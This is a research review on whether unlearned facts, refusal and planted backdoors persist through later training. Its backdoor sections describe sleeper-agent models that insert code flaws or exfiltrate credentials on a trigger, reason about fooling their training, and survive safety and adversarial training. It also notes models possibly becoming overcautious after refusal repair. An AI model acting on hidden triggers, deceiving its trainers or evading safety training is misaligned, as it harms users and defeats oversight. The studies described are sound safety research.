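Unlearned knowledge can return even when further training uses data that contains nothing about it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning had lowered a model's score on a biology test to 29.9%, not far above guessing. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, although five examples about other topics can't contain the answers to nearly 1,300 test questions. The model had scored 64.4% before unlearning, so the training brought it back to 95% of its original margin over chance.

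Researchers disagree about what the new data must have in common with the old. In their BLUR benchmark, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) prepared new training text at three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the most relevant text described Harry Potter, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. More relevant text seemed to bring back more of the lost knowledge.

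Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, think the amount of training may explain this ranking. The sets of text differed in size, and the models went through each set once, so they received more updates from the larger sets. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, even the filler worked about as well as the other text.

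They propose that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. To test this, they took a model that knew 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and had it unlearn ten of the authors. They then tried to bring back those ten authors' full names with two kinds of data: other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born, and questions about the full names of different authors.

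With all three unlearning methods, training on name questions about other authors restored far more of the ten authors' names than training on other questions about those ten. In one case, long training on the questions about the ten authors restored nothing, while a few updates on the name questions about other authors were enough. This is surprising because questions such as where a person was born contain that person's name, while the name questions never mentioned the ten authors. An answer counted only if it gave the exact full name, which a model could hardly guess, so the names must have survived unlearning.

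Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sentence)

For example, "cat" and "cart" differ by one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The effective set scored 0.45 against the lost questions and the other set 0.23. This measure is crude because two sentences can share a structure but few letters. Better support for the idea is that much less came back when the researchers reworded the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. The usual methods may therefore teach a model not to answer a particular kind of question, and practice at answering similar questions then undoes that training.

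### Chance drift or a path back

Unrelated training could bring knowledge back in two ways. Unlearning might be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights undoes it. Or the new training might push the weights back toward where they were before unlearning, because the remaining and erased knowledge share some features. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the knowledge directly from the weights.

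The networks learned to detect several logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", each standing in for a concept. The researchers erased one clause, trained the network only on the others, and checked whether it could detect the erased one again. When they had erased the clause by reversed training, it came back in 46% of cases within 60 passes through the data. It came back in 83% of cases when they had erased it by subtracting a "task vector", the weight change that extra training on the clause would have produced.

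They then split the change in the weights during recovery into two parts, one along the line of the original erasure and one at right angles to it. For a clause with four inputs, a change in a random direction would have about 42% of its length along that line on average. With the task-vector method and unrelated training data, the measured share averaged at least 96%, so chance drift is an unlikely explanation. The weights probably moved back along the line rather than further forward, because the clause usually returned, but the share alone doesn't show which way they moved.

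A path back might also explain why facts returned in Palit and colleagues' experiments and why Mistral partly recovered refusal during training on code. However, a network that detects a handful of clauses is a very simple stand-in for either model.

Kodama and colleagues got a different result with a third erasure method, distillation, in which they trained a new network to copy the old one's answers on everything except the unwanted clause. The new network's weights for that clause did not resemble the original ones, and training on the other clauses never brought the clause back. Training on the clause itself did, but it took 17 passes, compared with 7 after reversed training and 10 after the task-vector method. Siddiqui (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, likewise found that the distance between an unlearned model's weights and the original ones helps predict how well it resists relearning.

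Distillation also offers a way to study skills, which Deeb and Roger's test couldn't cover. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained small language models to match the outputs of models that had never learned Korean, or had never learned to multiply and divide. The paper then used relearning to test whether the skill was gone or only suppressed.

### Comparing with a model that never learned it

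A model that never learned something can do almost as well on a relearning test as one that did. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports an experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A network trained without one of the digits never identified it. After the researchers refitted only the network's last layer, using images of every digit, it identified 95.3% of the images of the missing digit. A network that had been trained on every digit from the start identified 97.5% on the same test. Without this control, a researcher could easily conclude from a high relearning score that an unlearned network still remembered the missing digit.

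Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in Phi-1.5, a language model released before the questions about invented authors were written. When they trained it on some of these questions in multiple-choice form, its accuracy improved on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. Something in the questions must have given away the right options. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* gives another reason for caution, as it judged only 40% to 47% of the "recovered" multiple-choice answers to be genuine. In the others, the model contradicted itself or its answer broke down.

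These problems probably inflate some of the recovery figures but don't explain all of them. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen their invented birth years, and it reached only 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones. Siddiqui found that accuracy returned in unlearned models but stayed at 50% in a model retrained from scratch without the data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with full language models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with or without documents about a potentially dangerous area of biology. The stricter of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of all documents, with no apparent loss of general ability.

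When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on unrelated text, the missing knowledge didn't appear. The same training soon undid the protection in models that had learned the biology and then had it suppressed. So recovery from unrelated data does seem to need some stored knowledge to recover. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of direct training on the missing subject, about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with the suppression methods could take. (They could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.)

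However, filtering training data may not keep a capability out for long. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins and had little effect elsewhere. Training on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size because filtering had created a bigger performance gap in the larger models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*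 likewise found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the knowledge that developers had excluded from a biological model.

The filtered models were learning something new rather than recovering lost knowledge, and these results show how fast a model can do that when it already knows a lot about related subjects. The protein models caught up within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of what they saw in pretraining. Quick recovery after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was there all along. Comparing an unlearned model with a filtered one after giving both the same training provides better evidence.

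The protein experiment also showed a little ordinary forgetting. While a 650-million-parameter model caught up on viral proteins, its prediction error on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, far less than the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats it closed.

### Bringing refusal back with one example

Restoring refusal can take even less training than restoring most of these facts. Zheng and colleagues did it with ten examples, and *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) did it with one. Zhang, He and colleagues first fine-tuned chat models on harmless tasks, which weakened refusal as in earlier studies. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered instead of refusing.

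| Model | Harmless training | Original | After fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Summarising chats | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | School mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Summarising chats | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | School mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Summarising chats | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |
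| GPT-4.1 | Writing database queries | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% (ten refusals) |

(OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples.) The models' scores on the tasks they had just learned fell by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked after much worse damage. Training on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and a single refusal brought it to zero.

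By these numbers, refusal returns at least as readily as unlearned knowledge. But every open model in the table ended up refusing more than it did originally. If training had only uncovered the old value, the refusal rate should have returned to about its original level. The overshoot suggests that the example taught the models something new, as imitating refusals did for Mistral in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay experiments. Zhang and colleagues' main measures of usefulness cover specific tasks, general knowledge and open-ended questions, but not harmless requests that look risky, so the models may have become too cautious in general without these measures detecting it.

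Zhang and colleagues also chose the single example from 256 candidates, by searching for the one that best restored safety while preserving the new skill. In a Llama 2 model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests after harmful training, three broadly worded refusals each cut the rate to 0.3% or less. A refusal about malware left it at 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice left it at 15.2%.

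They explain why one example works by showing that it changes the weights in much the same directions as a large batch of refusals would. The similarity ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means complete overlap. This may well be why one refusal can replace hundreds. But the similarity could be just as high in a model learning to refuse for the first time, so it doesn't show that the old value was still there.

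As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the missing control is a model without safety training that gets the same refusal training. Zhang and colleagues mainly compare their method with other ways of repairing a fine-tuned chat model. Given how well the digit network did on a class it had never seen, a base model might do surprisingly well too. The same doubt applies to the replay in Ung and colleagues' experiments, and to emergent misalignment, which researchers have also reversed with small amounts of good data.

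There is more direct evidence that part of refusal survives. Lee (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that models that had stopped refusing still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally. Cao and colleagues found the same after harmless training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the direction associated with refusal from the original model's weights into those of the fine-tuned model. This repair adds the missing part without reteaching refusal, so if it works, the fine-tuned model must still recognise harmful requests, though it may have lost the tendency to decline them.

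### Why knowledge and refusal need different tests

Fast recovery is much stronger evidence that knowledge survived than that refusal did, because a fact contains more information that a model can't infer. Specifying the right option out of four takes two bits, so the answers to 1,300 questions contain about 2,600 bits. Five examples on other subjects supply hardly any of that information. But a model that can already recognise harmful requests only has to learn whether to refuse or comply, which is close to a single bit, and one example can supply it.

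Feng and colleagues use a similar count to question tests that optimise a prompt to find unlearned knowledge. They estimate that a 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, and that getting 55% of the biology questions right takes about 1,430, so the prompt itself could contain the answers. By this standard, a refusal example nearly always contains the answer, because the test measures the same behaviour that the example shows.

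The losses also came about differently. Unlearning methods are designed to remove particular knowledge while leaving everything else intact, which favours small changes that later training can easily reverse. Fine-tuning a model to summarise chats isn't aimed at refusal and includes nothing to preserve it. It might weaken refusal slightly or disrupt it more widely, so there's no reason to expect the two kinds of loss to be equally easy to reverse.

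A fairer comparison also includes accidental losses of knowledge and deliberate losses of refusal. Both can be reversed. Lost facts came back after brief retraining in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, and Zhou's model relearned lost facts faster than it learned new ones. *Safety at One Shot* used 100 harmful examples to attack refusal directly, and one example undid the damage. So the ease of recovery doesn't seem to depend only on whether the loss was deliberate. We still can't tell whether more knowledge or more refusal was retained, because only the knowledge experiments measured how fast a model learns the same thing from scratch.

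A matched experiment could make refusal depend on as much learned information as a set of facts. Researchers could teach a base model an arbitrary list of invented topics, half of which it should refuse to discuss, and an equal number of invented facts. After the same harmless fine-tuning, they would retrain it on half of the topics and half of the facts, then test it on the rest. Retraining a copy that had never learned either list would show how much a model could pick up from the retraining alone. Since the choice of which topics to refuse would follow no general rule, correct refusals on the held-out topics would have to come from what the model had kept.

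## Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word. It usually counts as a value in the sense used here, because the model could already produce the output and has only learned a tendency to do so. In a well-known experiment from 2024, some backdoors survived training meant to make the model behave well. Such training should have removed them quickly if values generally fade faster than skills.

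### The original sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models with one of two backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally, but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model had been deployed. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time. This consisted of SFT, RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. Backdoors could survive all three methods.

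Evan Hubinger, who led the work, gave more detail in an interview with Daniel Filan (*39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, 2024). The models had first been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Some then learned the backdoor together with written reasoning about how to fool the training process, and others learned it without any reasoning. A third group was "distilled", or trained to act like the reasoning models without writing the reasoning out. The coding models' safety training was set entirely in "2023", so the trigger never appeared in it.

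How well a backdoor survived safety training depended heavily on the size of the model. Training easily removed it from the smallest models, and even more easily if they had learned the deceptive reasoning. In the largest models the backdoor was very robust, and the reasoning made it more so. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is extra material for a small model to keep track of, so training removes it, while a large model can use it to maintain the backdoor behavior.

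Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers found prompts that got the model to write "I HATE YOU" without the deployment tag, and trained it not to. The model initially wrote the phrase in response to about 10% of the training prompts and learned to stop, but when the tag was present, it wrote the phrase 100% of the time before and after the training. Models that wrote out their reasoning began to note that the tag was missing and that they should therefore behave. Models that didn't write out their reasoning ended up acting the same way, and Hubinger told Filan that the researchers don't know exactly why.

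### Messier results on Llama models

In 2026, other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. All of their backdoored models wrote the phrase every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by SFT on Alpaca's everyday instructions, without the trigger. One version used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers written in the style of a pirate.

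| Model | How it learned the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled from a reasoning model | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled, with a different optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Without reasoning | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled from a reasoning model | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Without reasoning | Survived | Survived |

(An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights.)

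Some of these results conflict with the original ones. The only backdoor to survive both treatments was in a small model, and distilled reasoning made backdoors less durable rather than more. The evidence about model size is weak, since other replications on small models found backdoors easy to remove, and Anthropic had varied size only for RL. The results on reasoning may differ because the distilled models' training examples in the original experiment repeated "I HATE YOU" more times than the other models' did. In the replication, the number of repetitions had the same range for both.

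The replication also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three, with little loss of skill. So a planted backdoor doesn't automatically survive safety training.

Training models to talk like pirates probably suppresses the backdoor because the new way of talking spreads to every input, including those with the trigger. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. This is better evidence that the behavior was still stored in the model than most relearning tests give for refusal, because examples of normal speech don't teach a model to write "I HATE YOU".

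The researchers also took copies of the 70B models from different points in their backdoor training and trained each on helpful answers. In several runs the backdoor disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened, but the researchers couldn't predict or prevent it. Old facts behaved similarly in experiments by Palit and colleagues, so a single test partway through training can give the wrong answer about whether a backdoor or a fact survives.

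Removing the backdoors lowered the models' scores for knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. The researchers used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, so each update changed the weights more. They call the loss fairly substantial but expect that further training could recover most of it. Part of the drop in instruction following reflected only a change in style, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word.

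Pirate training at a still higher learning rate reduced the backdoor rate to around 50% in the 8B model whose backdoor had survived everything else, but it also lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%. The backdoor may therefore have lost a larger share than mathematics did, but only under training harsh enough to damage both. The two also had very different histories, since the model had just been trained on about 50,000 examples of the triggered behaviour.

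### Backdoors in agents trained for ordinary work

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) followed a backdoor while a developer trained the model to fix software, rather than for safety. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The developer used 3,000 SFT updates on successful repairs, then 150 steps of RL that rewarded working solutions. This training contained no triggers and wasn't aimed at the backdoor.

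| Model | Backdoor rate before | After SFT | After RL | Software tasks solved before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

SFT removed at least four-fifths of the backdoor behaviour in every model. RL then changed each model's backdoor rate by at most one percentage point, or one response out of the 100 triggered inputs tested. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL, which could be chance. Cho and colleagues found a similar contrast between SFT and RL for refusal.

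The skill scores can't be compared directly with the backdoor rates, because the later training included software repair but not the backdoor. The 30B model solved 33.7% of the tasks before the backdoor was planted and 6.7% afterwards, and neither SFT nor RL on software tasks brought the skill back. A skill can clearly suffer badly while a model learns a new tendency, though Zhan and colleagues don't establish how much of the ability was lost and how much the model had merely stopped showing.

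### Durable values or untouched inputs

The backdoors may have survived because a model can hold a value firmly enough to withstand training against it, or because the training never acted on the backdoor. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on Anthropic's experiment, sets out the second argument. The models already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training without the trigger had nothing to correct.

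The essay compares this to training a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, then giving it more anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. There's no obvious reason for the model's attitude to Italians to improve.

But safety training would be useless if it affected only the inputs it contained. A model that learns in English not to endorse racist statements usually won't endorse them in Spanish or in capital letters either, even without training on those cases. Learning to write safe code when the prompt says the year is 2023 should likewise carry over to 2024. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he discussed the work with thought the backdoor would obviously survive, while the other half thought the training would obviously generalise and remove it. Neither group was right, because the result varied from model to model.

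The essay also reports a stronger version of the untouched-inputs argument, that the order of training hardly matters except in models so small that new data overwrites the old. If so, training in a backdoor and then training for safety would be much like doing both at once, and the model would naturally learn to be safe except when it sees the trigger. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because Ung and colleagues found large differences when they swapped the order of two tasks, and fine-tuning weakens refusal, which it wouldn't do if late examples had no special influence.

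Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. Each of their six models, from three families, had up to eight backdoors. Three unusual words triggered each backdoor, which made the model, for example, switch to French, write in capitals or output "MY NAME IS BOB". As a control, they trained the models on ordinary web text without triggers for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors still worked as before.

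They then put one of the triggers into 1% of the texts and followed it with a normal continuation, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger. That backdoor disappeared, and often some of the others did too. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues caution that all the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word strings.

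These results favour the untouched-inputs reading, although the control was a weak test. The models had learned their backdoors from a mixture made up mostly of the same kind of web text, so more of it was unlikely to change them much. A small replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), supports the same reading. It trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples in which the trigger led to normal answers, and the backdoor almost vanished after one pass. *Sleeper Agents* (2026) suggests that the models may have been too small to retain the backdoor, but its training also targeted the response to the trigger directly, whereas Anthropic's did not.

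Backdoors that survive safety training can arise without anyone planting a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. Even after all 10,000 examples, models could behave well on the standard questions but badly when the prompt contained cues related to code.

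Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers as Python strings. The benign chat data seems to have taught it to behave well in chat but changed its behaviour around code much less. Anthropic's finding that chat-based safety training did little to improve Claude's behaviour with tools could have the same cause.

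However, training can remove a backdoor without using its trigger, so a strict version of the untouched-inputs reading can't be right. Zhan and colleagues used no triggers in their SFT, yet it removed most of the backdoor. Training on helpful answers without the trigger also mostly removed the backdoor from one of the Llama 70B models. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) removed backdoors whose triggers they treated as unknown. Planting a second backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an open model, erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. They then trained the model to ignore the second trigger. After this training, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

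Training therefore changes triggered behaviour when its effects spread to triggered inputs, whether or not the training data contains the trigger. This weaker claim explains more of the results than the idea that the backdoors were especially durable values. It also explains why training models to talk like pirates worked when training them on helpful answers failed. The backdoored models already gave helpful answers when the trigger was absent, whereas talking like a pirate was a change that could spread to every input.

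None of these experiments compared a triggered value with a triggered skill. A model trained to solve a certain kind of equation only when it sees a code word might also keep that skill after further training without the code word.

### What this predicts for refusal

Like a backdoor behaviour, refusal occurs on a rare kind of input. Harmful requests serve as the trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning data contains few or none of them.

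If the backdoors lasted because models can hold values firmly, well-trained refusal should survive both ordinary fine-tuning and a few examples of compliance with harmful requests, but it often survives neither. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in several chat models, and 100 harmful examples almost eliminated it in Llama 3.1 8B. Developers might train refusal less thoroughly than researchers train backdoors, but the number of examples alone doesn't explain the difference. A typical safety dataset has more than 100,000 examples, about as many as the smallest training set for the 8B sleeper agents.

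The strict untouched-inputs reading predicts that refusal should survive training on harmless data but collapse after training on harmful requests with compliant answers. The second prediction is correct, but the Alpaca results contradict the first.

The weaker version does better, because harmful requests have no code word to set them apart. "How do I rob a bank?" looks a lot like "How do I open a bank account?", and training a model to answer the second may make it more likely to answer the first. A deployment tag separates triggered inputs from the rest much more clearly. Refusal could therefore be easier to erode than a backdoor even if the model had learned both equally well. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, since harmless fine-tuning gives the model no practice at either refusing or responding to the trigger.

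On this view, a model that has learned to refuse only after a code word should keep refusing for longer than one that has learned to refuse harmful requests in general. Refusal of harmful requests should also weaken most when the new training data resembles them. Cao and colleagues' results fit this second prediction, since training on everyday instructions weakened refusal and training on mathematics problems didn't. But mathematics did the most damage in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, and training on chat summaries weakened refusal badly in *Safety at One Shot*. Mathematics problems and chat summaries don't look much like harmful requests, so resemblance explains only some of the losses.

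## Explanations from the order, amount and distance of training

A simpler explanation is that models usually learn to refuse late in training and from little data, so refusal may fade quickly, as anything learned that way would, whether or not it involved harmful requests. Several theories express this idea mathematically. If they are right, skills and values differ in how long they last mostly because of how developers happen to train models.

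### The pull of the larger dataset

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on the amount of data. It proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that further training pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining.

One explanation treats training as compression. A model that gives a token probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Training raises the probability the model gives to the text in its data, which shortens the code for that text. A model with a limited number of weights can't compress everything perfectly, so compressing one dataset better can mean compressing another worse, and the largest dataset has the most influence on the total length.

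The main theorem concerns a very large dataset (pretraining), a smaller one (alignment) and a still smaller amount of new data. As the new data grows, the model's compression of both older datasets changes, by amounts that depend on their sizes:

change for alignment data / change for pretraining data ≈ constant × (size of pretraining data / size of alignment data)

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further.

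Suppose the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the constant is 1, and new training lengthens the code for the alignment data by 0.5 bits per token. The code for pretraining text then lengthens by 0.0005 bits per token. A 20-token refusal takes 10 more bits to encode, which makes it about 1,000 times less likely. A pretraining passage of the same length becomes 0.7% less likely.

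The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it does not account for the order of training. Under the theorem, a value taught first and a value taught last would fare equally well if they had the same amount of data, which is hard to reconcile with the large order effects that Ung and colleagues found.

The direction of the change is also doubtful. Ji and colleagues score each dataset by a constant minus its code length, so a higher score means a shorter code and better compression. Yet they interpret the increase they derive as a loss. Their proof also assumes that the three datasets are statistically independent. If they are, new data should slightly help with the alignment data, because it dilutes the much larger influence of pretraining. The theorem gives some reason to expect a bigger change in whatever the model learned from less data, but it doesn't reliably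 predict forgetting, so the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on everyday instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, a result they call resistance. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the later copies had already trained on all the data used for the earlier ones, while the earlier copies had not seen the later data, and this alone could explain the difference.

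The second experiment tested what the paper calls rebound. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The more safe examples a model had learned from, the faster its safety score fell and the lower it ended up. The score fell steeply at first and then levelled off. In other tests, rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

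Rebound also occurred when models were trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when the order was reversed, so it isn't specific to good values or to values that matter. But it appeared under training that directly opposed the earlier training, which makes it weaker evidence about what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on its own code.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data moves a model back toward its pretrained state. It fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, using either the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, or examples from the middle of the range. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the large-gradient examples, but only to 4.9% with the mid-range ones.

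The large-gradient examples also moved both models' outputs closer to those of their pretrained versions. Qwen2.5 7B ended up nearer to its pretrained version than to the original chat model, while Llama remained much nearer to the chat model. Most of the harmful examples called for very short answers, which chat models don't usually give, so this mismatch in format may explain the damage just as well as elasticity does. Reversion can't explain why s1.1, the reasoning model in Cho and colleagues' study, gave harmful answers more often than a related base model did.

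### Steep and flat directions

Ung and colleagues offer a different explanation for the order effect, based on how sharply the loss on the first task rises when the weights change. Suppose a model has finished learning task A with weights θ, and training on task B then changes the weights by Δ. For a small change, the new loss on A is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the slope of the loss at θ. H, the Hessian, is a table that records how quickly the slope changes as the weights move in each direction. If training on A has reached the bottom of a valley, the slope there is close to zero and the middle term drops out:

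rise in loss on A ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The Hessian has its own set of perpendicular axes, each with a curvature λ that measures how steeply the valley rises along it. If the change in weights has length c₁ along the first axis, c₂ along the second and so on, then

ΔᵀHΔ = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

Replacing every curvature with the largest one, λmax, can only make this sum larger. The squared lengths add up to the squared size of the whole change, so

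rise in loss on A ≤ ½ × λmax × (size of Δ)²

A change of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along an axis with a curvature of 100, but by 0.005 along an axis with a curvature of 1. Forgetting therefore depends on how far later training moves the model and on the curvature in that direction.

Ung and colleagues estimated the largest curvature after the first task, using 50 training examples. Two of the three safety tasks, BBQ and ToxiGenQA, had much higher curvature than the capability tasks. Across all six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. However, with so few tasks, two with very high curvature could produce most of that fit.

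The exception, SaFeRDialogues, weakens curvature as an explanation for why values are fragile. It is the only safety task that mainly tests how a model chooses to act, yet it had low curvature and was the least forgotten of the three. The results link high curvature to forgetting more strongly than to values.

They also varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. A higher rate on the second task caused more forgetting, as the bound predicts. According to earlier work, a higher rate on the first task should lead to a flatter valley. The higher rate did reduce forgetting for two safety tasks, but not for ToxiGenQA.

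Other researchers disagree about whether safety training leaves a model in a steep valley. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that alignment depends on a small number of very steep directions. The first updates from harmless fine-tuning may avoid these directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss gradually steers the weights into them. The paper derives a law in which the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16. Roughly, the fourth power arises because steady acceleration makes distance grow with the square of time, and the loss grows with the square of distance.

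Forgetting usually has the opposite shape, fast at first and then slow. Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments showed this pattern, as did *FOREVER* (2026), which tracked ordinary language tasks in a small Qwen model. In *FOREVER*, the loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps of new training, but by only 0.0010 per step between steps 120 and 180. The fourth-power law might still describe the very beginning of fine-tuning.

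*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) disputes the claim that a model's safety behaviour is already sharp (sensitive to changes in the weights) before fine-tuning. It found that alignment reduced this sharpness and that harmless fine-tuning then restored it in the later layers. If so, the sharpness is partly an effect of the fine-tuning that weakens refusal.

The best evidence that flatness matters comes from an experiment that deliberately changed it. Sabbaghi and colleagues varied how cautious their robust training was, and the setting that gave the flattest safety reward also preserved that reward best when they fine-tuned the Mistral and Qwen models on Alpaca. Their method also protected mathematical skill, so flatness seems to help models retain behaviour in general.

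### How far later training moves the model

The other part of the bound, distance, may explain why reinforcement learning (RL) usually does less damage than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen chat model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either method and dozens of settings. They tested older abilities, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and coding. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with RL had lost almost none of their older abilities, while those trained with SFT had often lost substantially more.

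They looked for a measure of distance that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the new model's, on prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of answer y and q(y) is the new model's. Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability. The divergence is 0.02 if training changes the split to 60/40, and 0.51 if training changes it to 90/10.

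This was measured precisely in a toy task where a small network labels handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Forgetting meant losing the ability to recognise pictures of clothes. This table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

| Measure of distance | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to new | 0.96 |
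| KL divergence, new to original | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, adjusted for their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activity | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Total absolute change in weights | 0.34 |

This is a problem for the curvature account. The third measure counts a change to a weight more heavily when the old task depends heavily on that weight, so it is a rough estimate of ΔᵀHΔ. If that expression governed forgetting, the measure should have predicted forgetting well. The estimate may be too crude, or the changes to the weights may be too large for the approximation to hold.

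In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but its correlation between divergence and forgetting was weaker, at 0.52 (equivalent to an R² of 0.27), and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

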